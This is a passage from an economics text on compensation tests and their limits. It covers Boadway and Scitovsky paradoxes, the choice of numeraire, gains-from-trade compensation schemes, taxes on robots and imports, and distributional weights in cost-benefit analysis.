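No term in this sum can be negative, because nobody needs more than the cost of their old basket to be as well off as they were with it. A term is positive if the person could save money by substituting the good that has become relatively cheaper. According to Feldman, contradictions of Boadway's kind are therefore normal when relative prices change, and the money total is less consistent than the compensation test it stands in for. Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, conclude that even when lump-sum transfers are feasible, a change needs a positive total to pass the compensation test, but a positive total doesn't establish that the gainers could compensate the losers.

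Jones, in *The "Boadway Paradox" revisited*, traces the false gain to prices at which markets would not clear, and avoids it by letting prices adjust as the hypothetical payments take place. Johansson and Kriström (2022), in *The Boadway Paradox Revisited*, also find that a total calculated this way correctly shows that the gainers can't compensate the losers. In the example, Adam would have to hand back everything he had received, and the gain would disappear. This method is demanding because the analyst has to work out what every price would be after payments that nobody intends to make.

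In some cases, redistribution produces no false gain in the ordinary total. Every term in the formula is zero if relative prices stay the same, if people never substitute one good for another, or if there is only one good. Feldman describes the one-good case as the underlying assumption of much law and economics. There is also no false gain if everyone has identical tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions at every income, because moving money between such people leaves total demand, and therefore prices, unchanged.

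### The choice of yardstick

All of these calculations use money. Ellerman (2014) argues in *On a fallacy in the Kaldor–Hicks efficiency–equity analysis* that changing the unit of account can change which part of a transaction counts as efficient. His example comes from a textbook by the economist David Friedman. Mary has an apple worth 50 cents to her and a dollar to John, and she sells it to him for 75 cents.

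Measured in money, moving the apple from Mary to John creates 50 cents of value, because he values it at $1 and she values it at 50 cents. John's 75-cent payment creates no value, because it is worth the same amount of money to both of them. Friedman therefore says that the apple's transfer would be the same improvement if John stole it. Ellerman repeats the calculation in apples, using each person's own rate of exchange. The 75 cents is then worth three-quarters of an apple to John and one and a half apples to Mary.

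| Part of the sale | Value created, in money | Value created, in apples |
|---|---|---|
| Apple goes from Mary to John | 50 cents | 0 |
| 75 cents goes from John to Mary | 0 | ¾ apple |

Measured in apples, then, the payment is the efficient part, and the apple's change of owner is mere redistribution. An economist who used this unit could recommend that Mary take John's 75 cents, and could let politicians decide whether he should get the apple. Ellerman concludes that economists can recommend only the whole exchange on grounds of efficiency, which is a Pareto improvement in any unit.

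The example doesn't make the compensation test false. If John takes the apple, he could pay Mary and still gain, and if Mary takes the money, she could give John the apple and still gain. Each half of the sale therefore passes the test when the other half is the compensation. A defender of the usual method can answer that governments compensate people with money, not apples. That is a good reason to ask whether gainers could pay in money, but it doesn't show that the payment is irrelevant to efficiency. Economists assume it is irrelevant when they approve the first half of an exchange and leave the payment to someone else.

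The choice of unit can also decide whether a public project passes the test. Suppose a new hectare of public woodland would cost two residents $50 each. The richer one would pay $100 for it and the poorer one $20. In money, the richer resident gains $50 and the poorer one loses $30, so the project passes by $20. In hectares, the richer resident gains half a hectare, because $50 is worth half a hectare to them. The poorer one loses one and a half hectares, because $50 is worth two and a half hectares to them, so the project fails. Brekke (1997), in *The numeraire matters in cost-benefit analysis*, makes the general point that using money as the unit favours those who value money least.

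Two replies appeared in the same journal the next year, but neither shows that an unweighted sum of dollars gives the same result in any unit. *Does the choice of numeraire matter in cost-benefit analysis?* (Johansson 1998) argues that a properly conducted analysis does, but admits that it needs the social value of extra income to different people, which nobody can observe. *Distribution matters in cost-benefit analysis* (Drèze 1998) accepts that unweighted totals can depend on the unit and counts this as one reason to stop using them.

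### How often do reversals happen?

Many applied economists regard Scitovsky's reversal as a curiosity, but critics of cost-benefit analysis have emphasized it. One of these critics, the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, used a two-person example like Adam and Eve's in 1980. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) answers that such examples depend on conditions that real projects rarely meet.

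One condition is that the economy is making the wrong goods. Suppose the land and labour that make one bread could make one cloth instead. In X, Eve would rather have cloth than her 8 bread. If producers switched, she would have 13 cloth and a well-being of 26, while Adam stayed at 4. A similar switch in Y would give Adam 26 and leave Eve at 4. A move from either improved state to the other fails the test, because both lie on the same frontier. Just and colleagues accept that this answer doesn't help where a market failure that the government can't correct keeps the economy from its best mix of goods.

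These examples also assume that nothing is lost when compensation is transferred. If 30% of whatever Adam or Eve handed over were lost, neither the move from X to Y nor the move back would pass the test.

The compensation test is easier to defend for technological change. A new technique usually adds to what an economy can produce without taking anything away, since people can still use the old one. If the economy can make every combination of goods it could make before, and some larger ones, the new utility frontier can't fall inside the old one at any point, so a reversal is impossible. Governments can also build many projects at different scales or in phases, which lets them choose among a range of production possibilities, so it matters less whether any two cross.

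In the 2012 paper, Just, Schmitz and Zerbe also argued that when production possibilities stay fixed, a reversal requires an inferior good, one that people buy less of as they get richer. They corrected this in *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods* (2013), which gave an example of a reversal with no inferior goods. They then argued that reversals should still be rare, because they require each person's luxury to be the other's necessity.

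This condition is too strict as well. Suppose Adam always spends four-fifths of his income on bread and Eve spends four-fifths of hers on cloth. Neither good is a luxury for either of them, because their budget shares never change. If Eve has nearly everything in X and Adam has nearly everything in Y, the move from X to Y passes the compensation test, and so does the move back. A reversal requires people with different tastes, a large shift of income between them and a change in the mix of goods. That combination is unlikely when a town builds a bridge, but not when a whole industry moves abroad.

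Schmitz and Zerbe, in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis*, describe the occurrence of reversals as "severely limited", and Just and colleagues say that reversals rarely if ever appear in empirical studies. But the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that reversals are rare, because cost-benefit studies normally hold relative prices constant and so can't detect a contradiction that arises only when those prices change.

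### Changes that move wages and prices

Trade and automation can alter wages and prices across an economy, and the practical reply is hardest to assess for changes this large. It still has some merit, because even a very large invention need not make the frontiers cross. A power loom, for example, doesn't prevent anyone from weaving by hand.

But that argument lets production change as part of the compensation. The HET Website distinguishes a weak form of Kaldor's test, which allows this, from a strong form, in which gainers can only hand over goods the economy already produces. Under the strong form, frontiers can cross even if the economy can still produce everything it could before the invention. If mechanisation has left an economy with plenty of cloth and little bread, the losers can't receive more bread until workers and land move back into making it. And if the old workshops have closed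 and nobody has learned the old skills, the economy may no longer be able to produce the earlier mix of goods.

The money total is less secure than the frontier argument, because its error grows quickly with the size of the price change. Take a person with $100 who always spends half of it on bread. The false gain in Boadway's formula is the difference between what their old basket costs at the new prices and what they would need to be as well off as before. Their contribution to it would be:

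| Rise in the price of bread | False gain per $100 of income |
|---|---|
| 10% | $0.12 |
| 20% | $0.46 |
| 100% | $8.58 |

When a price change is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the error. The net gain in the textbook tariff diagram also grows with the square of the price change, so the error can be similar in size to the gain the diagram is meant to measure. A small country that trades at world prices avoids part of this problem, because compensating its own workers would not change the world price of cloth. The payments could still change its wages, rents and the prices of local services.

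In an interview late in life, quoted by Glick and Lozada, Samuelson called it "technically wrong" to measure welfare by adding up consumers' surplus from areas under a whole market's demand curve when the value of an extra dollar to each buyer is changing. Feldman writes that the applied economist has to hope that relative prices don't change too much, and then "make a leap of faith". When economists use this total to judge a technology that halves the wages of one occupation and doubles those of another, they already know that relative prices change too much.

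## Can real taxes and transfers make the losers whole?

Most objections to the compensation test no longer apply if the gainers actually pay the losers. Economists have proved that a country opening to trade could always compensate its losers this way with ideal transfers. Real governments have only cruder taxes and transfers, which may be too imprecise or expensive to make the losers whole.

### The gains-from-trade theorem

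According to the gains-from-trade theorem, a country that opens to trade can use lump-sum transfers to make every household at least as well off as it was without trade. Paul Samuelson began the modern work on this question in 1939, and Jean-Michel Grandmont and Daniel McFadden published a general proof in 1972.

Suppose a country makes and consumes 100 units of bread and 100 of cloth, both priced at $1 per unit. On the world market, bread costs $1 and cloth costs 50 cents. When the country opens to trade, its producers switch to making 120 units of bread and 70 of cloth. At world prices, this output is worth $155, compared with $150 for the old output.

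The government can now pay or charge each household the difference between what its old basket costs at world prices and what the household now earns. Together, households need $150 for their old baskets and earn $155, so the government has $5 left over. Everyone can afford what they had before, and some will be better off by buying more of the cheap cloth.

To put this generally, let p be world prices, x the goods that the country made and consumed before trade, and y its output afterwards, and write p·x for the value of x at prices p. Competing producers choose the output that is worth most at the prices they face. They could still have produced x, so

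p·y ≥ p·x

The transfers add up to p·x − p·y, which is zero or negative, so the government never runs a deficit. The same reasoning applies to a new machine, as long as producers can still use the old technique.

### Why governments can't make these transfers

These lump-sum transfers would have to differ between households. Diamond and Mirrlees, in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971), distinguish such payments from poll taxes, which are the same for everyone or for everyone in a large group, and consider individual lump-sum taxes infeasible in a large economy. To set them, the government would need to know what each person consumed before trade and could earn afterwards. People know this better than officials do, and anyone who expects compensation has a reason to overstate their loss.

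This ignorance can be expensive even if taxes waste nothing. In the earlier import example, buyers gain 100 and 60 workers lose a total of 60. If half the workers lose 0.5 each and half lose 1.5, but the government can't tell them apart, it has to pay all of them 1.5 to be sure that nobody loses. This costs 90, which leaves the buyers 10 ahead. If half the workers lose 0.2 each and half lose 1.8, paying everyone 1.8 costs 108, more than the buyers gain, although the workers' total loss is still 60.

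Governments can't easily find out how much people lose by asking them. Sallee (2019), in *Pigou Creates Losers*, points out that once a government has raised a fixed sum, giving one person more leaves less for others, so no rule for dividing it can give everyone an incentive to report their losses honestly. Letting people opt out of both the policy and the payment doesn't work either. Those who expect to lose would leave, and the lost tax revenue would shrink the payments to everyone else and drive more people out.

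It is especially hard to tell whether workers who change jobs have gained or lost. In *Occupational Choice and Compensation for Losers from International Trade*, Ichida (2005) gives an example in which everyone could work as either an opera singer or an economics professor, and the government observes only how good people are at the job they have chosen. Two people who now earn $45,000 as professors look the same to the government, but one may have left a singing job that paid $50,000 and the other one that paid $40,000. Ichida finds that to ensure that nobody loses, the government has to overcompensate some of the people who switch. The government could use old payslips to tell the two professors apart, but if it always made up the whole difference between old and new pay, workers would have no reason to look for better-paid jobs.

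### Holding household prices still

Dixit and Norman (1980), in *The Gains from Free Trade*, found a way to avoid these questions. The government taxes or subsidises everything households buy and sell, including their labour, so that the prices they face stay the same when trade opens. Households then have no reason to change what they buy or the hours they work, and nobody is better or worse off. Producers face world prices and switch to output that is worth more.

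In the bread and cloth example, households go on paying $1 for cloth, so the government collects 50 cents on each of the 100 units. Households earned and spent $200 before trade. Firms now take in $155 and pay it all to workers and owners, so the government has to add $45 to keep household earnings at $200. It does this by subsidising some kinds of earnings, such as weavers' wages, and taxing others, such as the rent on wheat fields.

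| Item | Effect on the treasury |
|---|---|
| Tax on cloth | +$50 |
| Net subsidy to earnings | −$45 |
| Surplus | +$5 |

The surplus is the same $5 as before. If q stands for the old prices, the cloth tax and any similar taxes raise q·x − p·x, while the net subsidy to earnings costs q·x − p·y. The difference is p·y − p·x, which can't be negative. The government can then make everyone better off by slightly lowering the tax on a good that everyone buys. It needs to know the old prices, but not who would have lost from the new ones.

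Under this scheme, buyers pay the same price for cloth as before trade, and gain from cheaper imports only through their share of the surplus. The rest of the price cut protects people's earnings.

Dixit and Norman's argument also covers a move from restricted trade to free trade, provided the country was not using its restrictions to push down the world price of its imports or push up the price of its exports. A large country that can do this may lose more from worse prices than it gains from extra trade, leaving no surplus to share.

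### Why production should stay efficient

Dixit and Norman's scheme separates the prices households face from the prices producers face. Diamond and Mirrlees had used the same separation to work out how a government should tax when it can't make individual lump-sum transfers but can tax all goods and labour at any rate. They concluded that the government should keep production efficient, even though its taxes will distort what households buy and the distribution of income won't be ideal.

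Suppose that, under the taxes a government has chosen, the economy could still make more of some goods without making less of any other. The government could then cut the tax on bread a little. Everyone who buys bread would be better off, and the economy could produce the slightly different mix of goods they would then want. The original arrangement therefore can't have been the best available.

A tariff makes production inefficient because it leads domestic firms to make cloth that the country could get with fewer resources by making and exporting bread. A tax on machines similarly leads firms to use more labour than they need. On Diamond and Mirrlees's reasoning, a government should leave imports and machines untaxed and redistribute by taxing households. But their proof assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output (constant returns to scale) and that competition leaves no profits. If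 owners receive profits, the government may want to influence those profits by changing the prices producers face.

Diamond and Mirrlees describe the best policy for a government that already sets its taxes as well as it can, while Dixit and Norman start from whatever situation existed before trade and show how to change it without harming anyone.

### Workers who can't easily move

Under Dixit and Norman's taxes, weavers and farm workers earn as much as they did before trade. If weavers can become farm workers without retraining or leaving home, firms that grow wheat can hire them, and production shifts. But a weaver who would have to retrain or leave home has no reason to do so for the same pay. If nobody changes jobs, the country goes on making 100 units of each good, worth $150, and the surplus falls to zero, leaving everyone as well off as before trade.

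Feenstra and Lewis (1991), in *Trade Adjustment Assistance and Pareto Gains From Trade*, propose adding a subsidy for people who change industries. The government can offer everyone the same sum, and it needs to know only how the cost of moving varies across the workforce, not what it would be for any particular worker.

Suppose each weaver who moves adds $10,000 to the value of national output, and the weavers' moving costs are spread evenly between zero and $20,000. If the government offers $5,000 to move, the quarter of weavers with costs below that will accept. Since taxes hold pay constant, the extra output goes to the treasury, which collects $10,000 and pays out $5,000 for each move. After moving costs, the movers gain $2,500 on average, and those who stay keep their old pay.

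The scheme still leaves some gains unclaimed. Half the weavers have a cost below $10,000 and ought to move, but a subsidy large enough to persuade them all would leave the treasury with nothing. The government can't identify the workers with low costs, so they keep part of the subsidy as a bonus.

### Income taxes that treat all workers alike

Dixit and Norman's method also needs a separate tax rate for each kind of labour. If trade lowers weavers' wages and raises programmers' wages, the government has to subsidise weaving and tax programming, even when a weaver and a programmer earn the same. An ordinary income tax can't do this because it depends only on how much people earn.

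In 1999 Hisahiro Naito showed that a government limited to such a tax may want to make production less efficient. For example, an unskilled worker who earns $10 an hour makes $400 in a 40-hour week, and a skilled worker who earns $20 an hour can make the same amount in 20 hours. If the government gives generous help to people who earn $400, skilled workers may cut their hours to qualify, which limits how much help it can give. If a tariff on goods made by unskilled workers changes the wages to $11 and $19, the unskilled worker earns $440, and the skilled worker needs about 23 hours to match it. Skilled workers then have less reason to cut their hours, so the government can give more to low earners.

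The tariff wastes some output, but for a small tariff the waste grows with the square of the tariff's size, while the benefit from easier redistribution grows in proportion to its size. A small enough tariff is therefore worth having. David Spector (2001) and others studied other models in which the government has only an income tax, and also found that the best policy need not keep production efficient.

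Emmanuel Saez objected in 2004 that workers choose their occupations in the long run, and that production should then stay efficient. In *Generalized Production Efficiency* (2025), Jacquet and Lehmann trace the disagreement to whether the government can tax each kind of labour separately, as it can in Saez's model but not in Naito's.

Jacquet and Lehmann prove that taxes which can target the income from each factor of production, such as each kind of labour or capital, can turn any small output-raising change into a Pareto improvement. Suppose a weaver earns $40,000 and pays 25% tax on each extra dollar. If weavers' wages fall by 1%, the weaver loses $400 before tax and $300 after it. The government can cancel the loss by cutting the tax rate on weaving income by 0.75 percentage points. The weaver then takes home as much as before, both in total and for an extra hour of work. If the government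 makes a similar adjustment for every kind of income, up or down, everyone works and consumes as much as before. The treasury therefore receives the whole increase in output and can share it out.

This argument does not require perfect competition or a tax system that was well designed to start with. It applies to tariff cuts, competition policy and new technology. Scandinavian governments, for instance, tax labour income and capital income separately. If a tariff cut raises the return on capital and lowers all wages by the same percentage, they can raise the tax on capital income, lower the tax on labour income and leave nobody worse off. But if the tariff cut lowers unskilled wages and raises skilled ones, the method fails, because both kinds of workers pay tax under the same schedule.

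Jacquet and Lehmann acknowledge that many countries' tax systems lack the flexibility their theorem requires, so it can become "an impossibility theorem" in practice. If a country tried to tax each occupation at its own rate, employers and workers would have a strong incentive to relabel jobs. For example, if weavers' tax rate fell because of imports, many people who do other work might soon be classified as weavers. For governments without such separate taxes, Jacquet and Lehmann offer a formula that adds a policy's effect on output to the effects on income distribution that taxes can't undo. Using the formula requires a judgement about how much different people's incomes matter, which a Pareto improvement would not require.

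### Losses that governments can't predict

A government could give up on taxing each kind of labour and instead pay people according to traits that go along with large losses, such as where they live or how many children they have. Sallee derived a condition for when this must fail. Let c be a person's loss from a policy before any benefits, and T the payment that the government makes to them. The targeting error is the gap between the two. Someone must end up worse off if

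average of |c − T| > 2g − d

where g is the average benefit from the policy to the people who bear its costs, and d is the average shortfall between total losses and the money available for payments.

The 2 appears because, when the government has exactly enough money to cover all losses (d is zero), every dollar it overpays one household is a dollar it underpays another. Underpayments therefore make up half of the total error. The policy's benefits have to cover these underpayments, so the average benefit must be at least half the average error. Even that may not be enough, since the benefits may go to the wrong households.

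Sallee tested the condition on a petrol tax intended to reduce carbon emissions. A small tax costs each household roughly in proportion to the petrol it buys, so he used spending data from nearly 200,000 American households surveyed between 1996 and 2016. Households spent an average of $1,820 a year on motor fuel, but the amount varied widely, with a standard deviation of $1,716. Income, location and household structure predicted only about a third of the variation. The prediction errors were far too large for a Pareto improvement, and more than a third of households still lost under his most detailed payment scheme.

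Data on the vehicles people owned improved the predictions only modestly, and basing compensation on it would have rewarded people for keeping cars that use a lot of petrol. Paying households according to how much petrol they buy would match their losses perfectly, but it would also cancel the incentive to buy less. Sallee found that consumption of electricity, natural gas, alcohol and tobacco was no easier to predict. Some of the unexplained variation may come from survey errors, since people had to recall three months of spending, so true losses could be somewhat more predictable than these results suggest.

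The losses from trade and automation differ from those caused by a petrol tax. Governments can observe a factory closure and list the people who worked there. It is harder to identify someone whose hours were cut at a firm that stayed open, or who would have been promoted if imports had not arrived. Sallee's condition also depends on the gain per person. When the gain is large, payments can be less accurate and still compensate the losers, so the same crude payments could be enough for a very productive new machine but not for a minor tariff cut.

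### The price of delivering a dollar

All these problems raise the cost of compensation. Let k be the dollars the gainers give up for each dollar of loss the government compensates. In the import example, covering the workers' loss of 60 costs the buyers 60k. The buyers gained 100, so full compensation is possible only if k is below 100/60, or about 1.67.

| Cost per dollar, k | Cost of full compensation | Left for buyers |
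|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 1.25 | 75 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 120 | −20 |

At k = 2, the buyers could pay the workers 40 at a cost of 80, so partial compensation is still possible, but someone has to lose. Hicks would have withheld approval in such cases.

The limit on k depends on the ratio of gains to losses, and for many reforms it is below 1.67. In the textbook tariff example, consumers gain $275 while firms and the government lose $225, so compensation is possible only if k is below 1.22.

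Mistargeted payments and wasteful taxes can together push k over the limit even when neither would alone. If the government pays all 60 workers 1.5 because it can't tell who lost only 0.5, it spends 90 to cover losses of 60, which makes k 1.5 before counting any harm from taxes. If raising the money wastes another 15 cents per dollar, the total comes to 103.5, which is more than the buyers can afford.

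### Compensation through the income tax

In *Generalized compensation principle* (2023), Schulz, Tsyvinski and Werquin worked out how a government could compensate people using only the income tax, and whether it could afford to. Nathaniel Hendren and others had already extended the compensation test to income taxes that affect how much people work, but they assumed that wages don't respond to the tax change.

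With fixed wages, the government cuts each loser's tax by the after-tax income they lost and raises each winner's tax by the after-tax income they gained. The reform also changes the tax on an extra dollar of income, so people adjust their hours. This hardly affects their own well-being, because they were already working about as much as they wanted to, but it affects revenue. For example, a payment that shrinks as income rises discourages people from earning more, so the government collects less tax. If the budget still balances after these effects, Schulz and colleagues call the original change compensable.

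When wages do respond, each round of compensation creates new gains and losses. Suppose a tax cut leads shop workers to work longer hours. The extra labour pushes down the wages of other shop workers, who then need compensation too, which changes hours and wages again. Schulz and colleagues found a formula for the tax reform that this process settles on. The reform tends to spread tax cuts over all incomes below those of a group that suffers a sharp loss, instead of concentrating them on that group.

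They applied the formula to robots in the United States, using Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's estimates of how wages respond to one extra robot per thousand workers, roughly the increase between 1990 and 2007.

| | 10th percentile (about $9,500 a year) | 85th percentile (about $75,000 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of robots on wage | −0.76% | +0.06% |
| Tax change if wages are fixed | −$73 | +$33 |
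| Tax change if wages respond | −$70 | −$58 |

The low earner gets back about 97% of the lost income in the version where wages respond. The high earner gains from robots but still gets a tax cut, because the reform leads high earners to work more, which lowers their wages. The compensation leaves the government with a deficit of $145 per worker, compared with $47 without it. By this measure, the gains from robots are too small to compensate those who lose.

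But the measure covers only part of the gains. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared areas where industries adopted many robots with areas where they adopted few, so their estimates miss benefits that reach the whole country, such as lower prices. Firms in the model also earn no profits, so the measure omits any gains to the owners of robots. Most workers in the estimates lose, so the government has very few gainers to tax. The deficit shows that wage gains couldn't cover the wage losses, but robots could still pass the compensation test if the country counted and taxed their other benefits.

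The model also matches each income with one type of worker. In reality, people on the same income may have lost very different amounts, so the reform can make up the average loss at each income but not each person's loss. The reform is also less accurate for large shocks. In a simulation of a shock to middle-income wages, it offset at least 95% of the losses when wages fell by 1%, at least 78% when they fell by 5%, and at least 53% when they fell by 10%.

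### Taxing robots and imports

If a government can't undo a change in wages through income taxes, it may do better to prevent part of the change. Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, used Naito's argument to estimate how heavily the United States should tax robots and Chinese imports. They treat each extra robot's effect on inequality as a side effect that its buyer ignores, much like pollution. A tax can make the buyer take it into account.

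Their estimates come from a thought experiment in which the government slightly reduces the number of robots and adjusts the income tax so that well-being at every rank of the income distribution stays the same. If the government has money left over, the robot tax was too low. The best tax depends mainly on how robots change the wages of higher earners relative to those just below them, how much people are taxed on extra earnings, and how strongly they respond to taxes. If robots lowered all wages by the same percentage, the best tax on them would be zero.

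The resulting taxes are small. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), an MIT News article, reports estimates of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value and 0.03% to 0.11% for trade, given current American income taxes. The tax on a $100,000 robot would therefore be at most $3,700.

An April 2022 draft by Costinot and Werning put the robot tax higher, between 3.78% and 6.42%. Its main estimate of 4.28% uses Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures and assumes that a 1% rise in the reward for work makes people work 0.5% more. The highest figure assumes that a general pay rise leaves hours unchanged, because people choose more leisure as they get richer. The tax on Chinese imports is much lower than the tax on robots. Imports and robots have similar estimated effects on relative wages, but Americans spend far more on Chinese imports, so each dollar of imports does less to widen inequality.

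Even a tax set at the right rate would not make the losers whole. Costinot and Werning hold well-being constant at each rank, such as the 30th percentile, but not for each person. If robots push a welder from the 60th percentile down to the 30th and someone else moves up, the distribution of well-being can stay the same while the welder is much worse off.

A heavy tax on machines makes sense mainly when the government can't change its income tax. In one of Costinot and Werning's simulations, the government cares only about the poorest people. The best tax on machines is about 126% if the income tax is fixed at 27%, but 5.4% if the government can choose both taxes. The benefit of taxing machines alone is tiny compared with that of reforming the income tax.

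The best robot tax may also fall as robots spread. In a simple version of the model, cheaper machines increase inequality, but each additional machine adds less to it, so the tax per machine falls. In their 2018 working paper, Costinot and Werning found that technological progress is always welcome, even when the government's tools are limited. They assumed that the government adjusts its taxes as well as it can afterwards, and they judged progress by the government's overall social objective, so some people could still lose.

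In *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, Uwe Thuemmel assumes that robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive, and finds that the best policy may be either a tax or a subsidy on robots. Routine workers often earn middling wages, so raising their pay by taxing robots can narrow the gap with higher earners but widen the gap with lower earners.

*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) recommends taxing robots while the current generations of routine workers are in the labour force, and dropping the tax once they retire. It assumes that young people can choose between routine and non-routine occupations, while those already in routine jobs can no longer switch. The tax supports the wages of people who chose their occupation before robots became cheap. If it continued after they retired, it would encourage school leavers to train for routine jobs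 that robots could do for less.

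## How can the distribution of gains and losses be counted?

If a government won't or can't compensate the people who lose from a change, an evaluator has to judge the change with their losses still in place. The usual method is to add up everyone's gains and losses in dollars, regardless of who gains or loses. The main alternative is to give more weight to a dollar when a poorer person gains or loses it.

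### Counting every dollar equally

The American economist Arnold Harberger defended the usual method in a 1971 essay that he called an open letter to his profession. He asked economists to accept three postulates as a common framework: the price buyers will pay for a unit of a good measures its value to buyers, the price at which suppliers will sell it measures its value to suppliers, and economists should normally add up gains and losses regardless of whose they are.

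With these rules, two analysts who have the same data on a dam or a tariff should reach the same total, whatever their politics. People who care about distribution can look at it separately. Lozada describes Harberger's side as treating efficiency as a scientific question and distribution as an ethical one on which economists have no expertise. Blackorby and Donaldson disagreed, writing that a notion of efficiency independent of the income distribution "makes no sense in real-world economies".

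Lozada finds that the compensation test does separate the two, but with a serious drawback. His version of the test asks only whether people could redistribute the new goods so that everyone ends up better off than before, so any change that produces more of every good passes, even if it leaves everyone worse off. Suppose Adam, who favours bread, has 10 bread, and Eve, who favours cloth, has 10 cloth. Each has a well-being of 20 on the scales used earlier. Output then rises to 11 of each good, but Adam ends up with all the cloth and Eve with all the bread, so each person's well-being falls to 11. The change still passes because they could swap and reach 22 each.

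### Weighting by income

A distributional weight is the value given to one dollar for a particular person relative to one dollar for a person of average income. The usual formula is

weight = (average income ÷ person's income)^η

The exponent η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. If η is 0, every dollar counts the same, as Harberger recommended. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. A dollar to a worker on half the average income therefore has a weight of 2 when η is 1 and about 2.83 (2^1.5) when η is 1.5.

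| Person's income | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the average | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Half the average | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the average | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The import in the earlier example is worth 100 to buyers and costs workers 60. If the buyers have average incomes and the workers have half the average, the workers' loss counts as 120 when η is 1, so the import fails by 20. When η is 1.5, the loss counts as about 170 and the import fails by about 70. The import breaks even when η is about 0.74, because a dollar then counts 100/60, or about 1.67, times as much for a worker as for a buyer.

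Only the ratio between the two weights affects the result. If the buyers are as poor as the workers, the import passes the test at any value of η.

Estimates of η lie on both sides of 0.74. The *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* from HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, assumes 1.0 and cites estimates of 1.3 by Layard, Mayraz and Nickell and 1.5 by Groom and Maddison. *Globalization, Inequality and Welfare* (Antràs, de Gortari and Itskhoki, 2017) estimates that the actual American tax system would be the best available if η were only 0.35 to 0.5. With η at 0.5, the workers' loss counts as about 85, and the import passes.

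These estimates measure different things. Layard and colleagues used survey data to estimate how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. Robbins would have objected that this assumes different people's answers are comparable. The figure from the tax system reflects the outcome of American politics, and Antràs and colleagues suggest it may be low because rich people have more influence over taxes.

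η can also measure dislike of risk, which doesn't require comparing people's satisfaction. Someone choosing a policy before knowing whose income they would have might reject a gamble that was favourable on average, and η measures how much they dislike the risk. An η of 0 describes the risk-neutral chooser in Pi and Parisi's defence of Posner.

The simple formula can understate large losses, because a person's weight rises as they get poorer. Suppose average income is $50,000 and η is 1. A worker whose income falls from $50,000 to $35,000 has a weight of 1 at the start and 1.43 at the end. Adding up the loss dollar by dollar with the changing weight gives 50,000 × ln(50/35), or about $17,800, compared with $15,000 at the starting weight. If 1,000 other people on average incomes each gain $16, the change passes by $1,000 at the starting weights but fails by about $1,800 when the worker's weight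 rises with the loss.

### Weights based on what redistribution costs

Large weights can also make a wasteful project pass. If one person has 20 times the income of another and η is 1, the poorer person's dollar counts 20 times as much. A project that takes $100 from the richer person and gives only $6 to the poorer one would then pass, even if the tax system could transfer much more of the $100.

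Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, avoids this problem by deriving weights from the cost of redistribution. He asks how much it costs the government to make people at a given income $1 better off by cutting their taxes. If nobody changed their behaviour, it would cost $1 at every income. But some people take a job to qualify for the tax cut, some work less because they are richer, and others raise or lower their earnings towards the favoured level. These responses change how much tax the government collects. The weight at each income is $1 plus any revenue lost, or minus any revenue gained.

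Hendren estimated the weights using every American income tax return for 2012 and existing estimates of how people respond to taxes. Giving $1 to low earners through the earned income tax credit, a payment to people in low-paid work, costs the government about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to get a larger credit. A $1 tax cut for high earners costs about $0.65, because they earn more when their tax rates fall and pay tax on the extra income. The weights are above 1 for incomes up to about $43,000 and below 1 for higher incomes.

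Since 1.15/0.65 is about 1.77, making the poor $1 better off through the tax system costs the rich about $1.77. By this standard, the project that turns $100 into $6 is far too wasteful, because the tax system could turn the same $100 into about $56.

Applied to the import, the weights show whether the government could afford to compensate the losers through the income tax.

| Buyers who gain 100 | Workers who lose 60 | Revenue from taxing away the gain | Cost of making up the loss | Balance |
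|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners | Low earners | 65 | 69 | −4 |
| High earners | About $43,000 a year | 65 | 60 | +5 |
| Low earners | High earners | 115 | 39 | +76 |

In the first row, the import fails because the weight of 1.77 is just above the break-even weight of 1.67. As found earlier, $1.67 is also the most that delivering a dollar to the workers can cost if the buyers are to compensate them in full. The two limits match because each is the value of k at which 100 − 60k equals zero, where k is either that cost or the weight of a worker's dollar relative to a buyer's.

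For small changes, a negative total in Hendren's test means the government could keep the import out and adjust taxes so that everyone was better off than with the import. A positive total means it could let the import in and adjust taxes so that everyone gained. Either outcome requires the government to actually change taxes. Hendren accepts that if it doesn't, a change with a positive total still has losers, and it is unclear whether the change is desirable. His basic version also assumes that everyone on the same income gains or loses the same amount.

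Hendren also used the weights to adjust American economic growth for rising inequality. Income per household grew by about $18,000 between 1979 and 2012, but if the government had used taxes to share the growth equally, each household would have gained only about $15,000. Hendren puts the cost of the increased inequality at roughly $400 billion across 119 million households. He finds that the United States could not reproduce Austria's income distribution by changing its taxes, even though average income is higher in the United States.

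These weights measure the cost of redistribution under the existing tax system, and are a poor measure of how badly people need money. If a country had no taxes, changes in people's earnings wouldn't affect revenue, and every weight would be 1 however unequal the country was. Hendren's weights are therefore the better guide if a government is willing to change taxes, as people who would leave distribution to the tax system assume it is. If the government is unwilling, the weights can't show how much an uncompensated loss matters, and an evaluator still needs a value for η.

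### How much does inequality reduce the gains from trade?

Antràs and colleagues applied both approaches to American trade to find out how much smaller the gains become when a society dislikes inequality, and how much larger they would be if redistribution cost nothing.

In the model, every worker performs a different task, and the economy produces more when it can combine a wider range of tasks. Trade therefore raises output by giving each country access to foreign workers' tasks. But selling abroad has a fixed cost, which only the most able workers earn enough to cover. Everyone benefits from the wider range of tasks. The most able workers also gain foreign customers, so their incomes rise fastest.

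The government in the model redistributes through a progressive income tax, and higher tax rates discourage work. Antràs and colleagues assume that income after taxes and transfers follows the formula

income after tax = k × (income before tax)^(1 − φ)

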